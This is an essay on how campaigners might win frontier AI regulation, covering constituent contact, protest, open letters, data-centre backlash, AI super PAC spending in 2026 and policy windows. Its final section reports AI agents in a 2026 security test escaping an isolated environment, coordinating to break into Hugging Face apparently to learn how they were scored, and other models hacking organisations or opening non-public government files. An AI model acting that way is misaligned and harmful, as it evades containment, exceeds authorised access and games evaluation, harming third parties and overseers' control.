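Evidence from other subjects is mixed on how closely politicians follow the public. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, in which state legislators consistently took up subjects that people in their state were discussing, especially party supporters who followed state politics closely. But Schiff cites Barberá and colleagues, who studied 100 policy topics and found that Congress's priorities did not follow the general public's. Both findings could be true if politicians mostly listen to their own engaged supporters. A campaign that needs four Republican senators may therefore gain more from a few thousand committed Republicans in those senators' states than from a national majority.

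Tweets measure public attention, which may not lead to a law. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with what the federal government did on 1,779 policy questions. After accounting for the preferences of wealthy Americans and organised interest groups, it found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect. This is discouraging for campaigns that rely on public opinion. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. They may largely agree on AI as well. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, income and professional status also favoured safety, though less strongly than others did. Organised companies are probably a bigger obstacle to AI regulation than wealthy people in general.

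The best evidence that public opinion can change how legislators vote comes from a field experiment reported in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. They evidently hadn't known what their constituents thought, and took it into account once they did.

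Frontier AI may offer the same opportunity. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that between 66% and 85% of Republicans in each of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts supported a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Sending a member the figure for her own district costs almost nothing. It will work best on members who have assumed that their voters oppose regulation, and hardly at all on those who fear the president or a donor. A campaign could repeat Butler and Nickerson's design by sending the figures to a randomly chosen half of the members.

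### Emails and calls from constituents

ControlAI, the non-profit whose parliamentary briefings gathered 125 signatures, has also made it easy for its subscribers to email their representatives, which shows legislators that some constituents care enough to write. lgonza and a co-author report that British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails. ControlAI thinks these directly produced five to ten signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

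An email takes a subscriber a few minutes and costs ControlAI very little, so this result is better than it sounds. The emails' effect also depends on how they were distributed. If they had gone evenly to all 650 MPs, each would have received about 15, perhaps too few to notice in a full inbox. The estimate also relies on ControlAI's own judgment of which signatures the emails caused. Some of those politicians might have signed anyway, while others may have agreed to a briefing because of an email and been counted separately.

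Field experiments in the US suggest that contact can do more. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. A call is harder to ignore than an email, and few legislators would want to defend a vote against an anti-bullying bill. The effect on a disputed AI bill with well-funded opponents would probably be smaller. Still, the effect was larger than any that lobbyists achieved in Camp and colleagues' experiments, and it was on voting.

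Large numbers of supporters helped the most successful British precedent, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth also had 120 to 150 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and a public that already accepted that climate change was a problem. Greenpeace's later Climate Vote project struggled to turn enthusiasm into pressure. Its volunteers collected 223,737 pledges from voters but sent only 10,315 emails to candidates.

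ControlAI could test what its emails achieve with a randomized trial. About a quarter of its 200,000 subscribers are British, or roughly 75 for each constituency. It could choose half of the constituencies at random, ask subscribers there to write in the same week about the same clause, and ask the rest two months later. Comparing the two groups of MPs before the second group receives its emails would replace the estimate of five to ten with a measurement. Subscribers should write in their own words instead of sending a form letter.

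### Protest and the radical flank

Street protest can show that people care about an issue, because attending takes more effort than answering a poll. Its effects are hard to measure, since large crowds gather where an issue is already popular. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) gets around this by comparing places with and without rain on 15 April 2009. That day the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the US, and rain kept people at home in some places, more or less at random. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards.

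The Tea Party's rallies left behind local activists who kept working until the election and had a sympathetic party to work through. A single march by people who never meet again would probably achieve less. Protesters against data centres look more like the Tea Party, because they have neighbours, a site and a local decision to fight. A photograph in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) shows demonstrators opposing one project at the Utah State Capitol in May 2026.

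Movements often include a group with more extreme demands or methods than the rest. The radical flank effect is the change this group causes in support for the moderates. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement. Among AI protesters, PauseAI keeps to lawful demonstrations, while members of StopAI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

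In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. The 2,772 participants read about invented animal rights and climate groups. They supported the moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

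If that carries over to AI, Bernie Sanders' proposal to pause advanced AI development won't by itself make the public view audits more favorably. It could still help in Congress, where a company facing a possible ban has a reason to accept weaker regulation. The experiment measured how participants felt about invented groups, whereas real property destruction has victims, leads to prosecutions and can make a legislator reluctant to meet anyone from the movement. A campaign would be making a bad mistake if it encouraged property destruction because of one set of online experiments.

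### Open letters

An open letter from scientists or AI company employees is valuable because the signatories know the technology and some of them lose something by signing, though it adds little to the number of people who want rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and calling for a government moratorium if they refused. Neither happened. In May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that ControlAI uses in its briefings. Because the statement made no specific request, it was easy for company heads to sign and has remained useful for three years.

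The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to surveys that Dreksler and colleagues cite. ChatGPT was also spreading during those months, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the letters.

Letters from employees are most persuasive when they concern something only insiders can see. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. Letters like this give legislators a specific problem to address, witnesses to invite and a provision to draft. This one may have helped get whistleblower protection onto the list that California's expert group produced the following year, and from there into SB 53, but the timing alone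 doesn't establish that.

Letters lose force with repetition. By October 2026, heads of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 64% of Americans held that view, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Another general warning would repeat what these people already believe, but a letter from fifty engineers explaining why a specific audit clause is workable would give an undecided legislator new information.

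### Data centres as a carrier for frontier rules

Data centres have made AI a salient public issue, which years of warnings had not done. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36% of voters supported having a data centre nearby, 32% opposed it and the rest were unsure. In NBC's exit poll 11 months later, 76% were opposed. Data centres also made up by far the largest share of the AI policies that candidates discussed on their campaign websites, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in an OPB broadcast.

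On election day, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Voters chose restriction in 40, according to Free Press Journal, though counts differ between trackers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for voters to approve construction. None requires an AI developer to test a model or report an incident. They could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but analysts expect some projects to move to other states.

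Some supporters of frontier regulation see the backlash as an opportunity. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

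People's own explanations are less encouraging. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), an article by survey researchers, reports their August poll of 1,000 American adults. Asked why they felt as they did about data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, which is the concern frontier rules would address. Those rules would do nothing about water, noise or electricity prices.

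Companies can also meet the more common complaints without accepting any rules on their models. In Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026), voters supported data centres that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and so had an interest in this result, but Russell and colleagues found something similar when they tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. The reply that companies should build but protect consumers and pay their fair share beat the argument by 44 points, while the reply that the country should slow or stop construction beat it by only four. Opinion has hardened since then, as the ballot measures show, but in June Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026) still described voters' views as "deeply fluid".

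Politicians have responded quickly to the anger, which is evidence that salience influences them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, and he lost his election anyway. President Trump drew up a voluntary pledge to keep consumers from paying for the power data centres need, and Georgia's governor went to Washington to sign it, as Nolin reported in the *Georgia Recorder*. Both men gave angry voters something they had asked for, but neither measure limited frontier developers' freedom to build and release models.

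Even voters who want policy on AI itself may want something other than frontier AI regulation first. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), adults could choose any of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans. Legislators could pass that tax without regulating frontier AI and still truthfully tell voters that they had acted on AI.

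A campaign that wants to use the backlash therefore has to attach frontier rules to a decision about data centres. A state could offer tax breaks or faster permits only to data centres whose main customers publish safety plans and submit to independent audits. Residents would still want protection from higher utility bills, so the same law would have to include it. The legislature might then keep that protection and drop the audits, because hardly anyone at the public hearing came to talk about them.

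Before spending money on this, the campaign could test whether anger about data centres makes people care more about regulating frontier AI. It could survey people in towns that have just voted on a data centre, ask a random half about the data centre first, and then ask everyone whether a bill to require testing of frontier models before release would affect their vote. If the people asked about the data centre first are no more likely to say it would, the campaign would do better to look for voters who already care about how companies build AI.

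## Spending on elections

A group can find voters who care about how companies build AI and urge them to elect someone who agrees with them. With enough money, it can also try to decide elections itself, mostly by buying advertisements through super PACs. Such spending can make a legislature more inclined to regulate by changing who holds office or what incumbents expect to happen to them if they support a bill.

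Election spending may matter more for how it changes politicians' expectations than for how it changes who wins, because each race fills only one seat but hundreds of politicians are watching. Suppose a super PAC spends $2 million on a candidate who would vote for a frontier AI bill, against an opponent who wouldn't, and raises her chance of winning from 50% to 52%. On average, that adds 0.02 votes for the bill. If 20 sitting members notice and each becomes one percentage point more likely to vote for the bill because they hope for similar help, that adds another 0.2 votes. A group that wants to kill the bill can likewise sway members who fear it will spend against them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that AI super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

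### The crypto industry's model

The AI committees copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Fairshake raised an enormous sum, spent some of it punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties. Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) reports that the crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate money in those elections, and that the spending helped make Congress and the Trump administration friendlier to crypto. Some of those politicians would probably have been friendly anyway.

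Fairshake had an advantage that the AI industry lacks. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) points out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was already growing in both parties. Despite this advantage, Fairshake did badly in 2026, when it spent $166 million.

The committees rarely advertise about the industry that funds them. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements and fliers from AI and crypto super PACs only occasionally referred to either industry in the Illinois primaries of March 2026. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The same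 network supported both men. This is a sensible way to win votes, but it gives the winning candidate no mandate from voters on AI.

### Who spent what in 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, used to be a spokesperson for Fairshake, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS).

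Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Its founders are two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal laws replace them.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million |
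| Committee for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Committee for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Reported spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

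A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. It spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

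The two big networks' totals add up to about $117 million, but election filings support a smaller figure for direct spending on congressional candidates. A tracker run by the researcher Molly White shows that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $37 million of that, if we add the $27.4 million UA.News reports for primaries to the roughly $10 million Stan reports for the general election. That leaves about $42 million for all other AI committees, much less than Public First alone claims.

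Some of the gap arises because White's tracker counts only what super PACs report spending for or against federal candidates. It leaves out the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida, and the $3 million that Public First transferred to another committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. It would also miss general advertising about AI by the networks' nonprofit arms.

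Transfers also make it easy to count the same dollar twice. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then bought advertisements or saved it (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*). Adding the main committee's payments to those of Think Big and American Mission therefore gives a total that is far too high. Committees report again 30 days after a general election, and those reports are the best place to check the groups' claims.

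### Why the win rates are misleading

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of the time, compared with 59% for Public First. But Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Kovacevich adds that these groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

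A group can have a high win rate without having changed any results. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a three-in-eight chance. It could then expect 38 wins from the first group and three from the second, for a total of 41. That is exactly how many it got, so its money would have changed nothing. Now suppose each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance without its help. It could expect 8.5 wins and got 10, so it would have done better than Leading the Future despite its lower win rate, although luck could easily account for one or two extra wins.

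These chances are invented. A real comparison would need an estimate of each candidate's chances from before the super PAC got involved, a fair number of close races, and an adjustment for the national swing. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans regardless of AI money.

Spending on a safe seat can be worthwhile because the primary decides who wins it. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina. All three won their primaries in seats that Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described as all but certain to stay Republican. If another Republican would have won without the money and would have voted differently on AI, the group changed a vote in Congress very cheaply. The primary results don't show whether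 the money decided the races or whether the losing candidates would have voted differently.

Candidates can also lose seats that are considered safe. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Flint's Montana district as reliably Republican. Flint, whom President Trump had endorsed, won his primary but lost in November.

### The race that Alex Bores lost

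The biggest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target. Bores had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was one of many candidates for an open House seat. On 23 June 2026 he finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support Lasher. Public First spent about $15 million for Bores, and Rogelberg puts the total from all groups that favour AI safety rules at $19 million. That total slightly exceeds the combined $18 million from Leading the Future and Bloomberg, so it is hard to conclude that the AI industry simply outspent him.

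NDTV Profit called Bores's defeat possibly Leading the Future's "highest-profile achievement", but the group hardly took credit for it. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said the spending had helped raise the issue of AI.

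Calvin's account is plausible, but he had a strong reason to prefer it. Little-known candidates often start in single digits in the polls, and $19 million in support would raise most candidates' numbers. Since the attacks and the support came in the same campaign, nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed.

The race probably made almost no difference to how the district's member will vote on AI. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told both companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Bores might have championed regulation more actively, since he had negotiated a frontier AI law and Lasher had not led that effort. His defeat is a loss to supporters of regulation, but $27 million is a lot to spend on the difference between the two candidates.

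The lesson other politicians took from the race matters more. Leading the Future had threatened candidates whose AI policies "stifle innovation", and a legislator with less support than Bores might still take $8 million of attacks as a warning. Calvin argued the opposite in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, saying that the group entered the race "as a genuinely frightening force" and left it much less frightening. Some evidence supports his view. On the day Bores lost, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in which he openly attacked AI super PAC money. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill.

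The reaction also affected donors. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the group's funders, said he wouldn't give again and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

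### What the winners want

Public First helped to elect two people who have written AI laws. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, helped write that state's AI Act. As first passed, the Colorado act dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, not with frontier development. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, so his win is evidence that a candidate can run on the subject. It is weaker evidence that Congress has gained an expert on frontier models.

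The group also spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's commission on AI in the House. NDTV Profit says she narrowly won her primary, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory. If the race was close, Public First may have saved the seat of a member with real influence over an AI bill. It also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Support from Republicans like her helps a federal bill more than support from another Democrat.

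Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future supported may disappoint it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, now calls for "federal guardrails" and warns that AI "could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future also says it wants federal guardrails, so the disagreement will be over what they require and whether they replace state laws. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, still stresses "American innovation and competitiveness".

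A donor can therefore help to elect someone without controlling what they do in office, especially when voters are turning against the donor's position. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's spending.

### What money buys

Donors might still get something valuable, a meeting, from a politician who disagrees with them. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports the first randomised field experiment on this. In the summer of 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet with about a dozen of its members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. These were the offices of all House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

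Everyone hoping to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. Those offices got an email about "local campaign donors", and the rest got the same email about "local constituents". Neither email said that anyone had donated to the member being contacted.

| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
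|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors barely changed whether they got a meeting, but it made them much more likely to meet someone senior. The member or chief of staff attended in about eight of the 64 offices that were told the visitors were donors, compared with three of the other 127. These numbers are small, but Kalla and Broockman found that a gap this large was very unlikely to arise by chance. They were less sure about the gap in meetings with members themselves.

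The experiment doesn't show that donors get the laws they want. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to reveal an effect, and the proportion was the same in both groups. A meeting also matters less than it may seem, since professional lobbyists had no detectable effect in Camp and colleagues' experiments.

But it does suggest that money can matter before anyone spends it. The offices knew only that these people gave to campaigns, and that was enough. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who study only money already spent to police who study only robberies in which somebody fires a gun. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and plans to spend in 2028. A member of Congress who wonders where that money will go has a reason to take the group's calls, whatever happened in November.

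Evidence that donations change how legislators vote is much weaker. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review in which over 75% of the research on campaign finance was inconclusive or pointed the other way. Selection effects are a big part of the problem. Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, so donations can seem to influence votes even when they don't. If donors instead give to undecided politicians and win some of them over, the recipients may still vote with them less often than committed allies do, which hides the effect of the donations.

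Outside spending changes how citizens vote in some elections more than in others. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), a later paper by the same two political scientists, pooled 49 field experiments, and its best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. It found effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of the experiments tested letters, calls and visits, whereas super PACs mostly buy advertisements. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, found that an advantage in television advertising wins some votes, with larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. Both studies support spending on primaries for Congress, as Leading the Future mostly did.

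### Objections and the committees' replies

Molly White told WYSU (2026) that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both networks promote AI and rely on people who profit from it. Supporters of regulation have reason to worry about regulatory capture, because Anthropic might prefer rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. They can check whether Public First ever asks for a requirement that would burden Anthropic.

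Anthropic replies that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. It also barred Public First's nonprofit arm from spending its donations on elections. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because money that covers the nonprofit's other costs frees other donations for elections. By July the nonprofit had passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Public First Action's fundraising at $80 million in September, half of it from Anthropic. If it could spend only the other $40 million on candidates, the $63 million it says it spent on the midterms must include more money from other donors, or advertising that doesn't legally count as election spending. Public First could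 settle this by publishing a breakdown.

Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the group moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors.

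Voters may also punish candidates for their ties to the AI industry. After the election Bores called alliances with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". His best example is Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Republicans also lost other places they had thought safe, and the committees may have helped Graham because she was already in trouble. Her defeat suggests that the spending wasn't enough to save her, but it doesn't show that the spending made her lose.

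The same risk applies to money from Anthropic, as Lasher's speech showed. In November the Democratic National Committee adopted a rule for its 2028 presidential primary debates. To take part, candidates must denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and some nonprofits buy to support them or attack their Democratic rivals. The rule can't stop anyone from advertising, and it exempts advertisements that are only about policy. A group that supports regulation could therefore keep explaining its bill to Democratic primary voters, but a candidate might have to denounce advertisements the group bought to help them.

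Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accuses Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied to critics after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it "should focus on a broad coalition for action". He is right about the votes, but the same rule makes his group's job easier, since 41 senators can block a bill. A handful of Republican senators can still stop a bill, so Carson's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is too strong.

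For a donor who wants a federal frontier AI law, those senators are a better target than another Democratic House seat. The best opportunities are probably Republican primaries for open seats in safe states, where spending is more likely to affect the result and the primary winner will almost certainly take office. Before choosing a side, the donor should get each candidate's position on a specific bill, and spend nothing if the positions are the same. A Republican who has already voted for binding rules is also worth defending in a primary, because colleagues will notice whether anyone helps. The group can publicly announce that it defends such members, but it must not offer a member support in exchange for a vote, which could be bribery.

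## Preparing for and acting after an AI incident

An accident can change what legislators will accept, and unlike an election, it has no fixed date. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often for years. The politics stream covers elections, the national mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when all three come together, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say these windows are often fleeting.

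An accident supplies a problem, but regulation also requires a solution that somebody has already prepared and people in power who are willing to adopt it. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait" with their solutions. According to a summary of his book at Commons Library, a site for campaigners, the window for policy change can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

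Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that pushes an issue onto the agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He looks for events that are rare, harmful, concentrated on a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at the same time. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, warns that such an event does not guarantee change. It can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, and he expects any effects to show within two years.

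Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often these events produce laws. Scholars who use Kingdon's framework generally think that most windows close before anyone uses them, but this is a judgment rather than a count. Disasters that led to laws are easier to remember than those that didn't. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers would have to list every event in a field that met Birkland's definition before checking which ones led to binding rules.

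### Two disasters with different results

Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later tightened airport screening and cockpit security. Conservatives had wanted many of the Act's provisions for years, and aviation specialists had already discussed most of the security measures. Congress legislated before it had a full explanation of the attacks. The national commission investigating them began work more than a year afterwards and reported in 2004.

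The Columbine school shooting of 1999 did not lead Congress to restrict guns. Politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress then passed harsher criminal penalties and more funding for school security. Birkland attributes this response to the limits on what Congress could do. Public education is mostly a local matter, restricting entertainment would have been legally difficult, and gun control had proposals and sponsors but not enough votes. He suggests that repeated shootings may have made defenders of existing gun laws more resistant to change.

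### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models with their developers, published an independent assessment of the incident on 26 August. OpenAI had meant more than 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

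Other cases soon came out. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* lists three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during tests, the earliest in April, and one that a Meta model hacked. In September it became known that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health data. OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.

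The number of cases probably mattered as much as any one of them. Birkland notes that a single event can look like a fluke, while two close together look like a trend. In Kingdon's interviews with transport experts, air accidents came up only in 1979, after two serious crashes within a year.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | Two House members introduce a bill on emergency shutdowns | Nothing unless it becomes law |
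| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | OpenAI receives 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an industry-wide investigation | Answer formal demands, once the FTC issues them |
| 1 October | California's attorney general announces a subpoena to OpenAI | OpenAI must respond |
| 5 October | New York City Council questions AI companies | Testify under oath |
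| October | The British government proposes powers over AI companies in a cybersecurity bill | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| 19 November | House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Nothing |

By early December, none of these responses had changed what a frontier developer may build or release. The subpoena and the FTC's planned demands are binding, but they only require companies to hand over information. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. A parliamentary hearing in Sydney could likewise ask questions but not set rules.

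Legal compulsion affects how far companies cooperate with an inquiry. New York's council speaker said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build’* (2026). House members who had only asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August got some of them a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that OpenAI would fully answer Hawley, and calls his inquiry a "mild concession" to public opposition. The magazine's description of the inquiry is fair, although its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

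### What was already under way

The FTC's investigation was at least partly in preparation before the breach, though it looks like a response to it. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, an official said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had worried about the companies before July and that the breach made the matter more urgent.

The main federal bill also came first. In March, Scalise, Johnson and colleagues committed House Republicans to a national law, though mostly to give companies certainty (*House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*). Obernolte and Trahan published the draft behind the FRONTIER Act on 4 June. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another Senate bill in September, which had a different cause. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026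 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

If the FRONTIER Act passes in 2027, the breach may not be the reason, though people will be tempted to credit it. Many people make a similar mistake about nuclear power. Birkland cites research which found that the American nuclear industry had effectively stopped expanding by 1974, before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant that many believe ended its growth.

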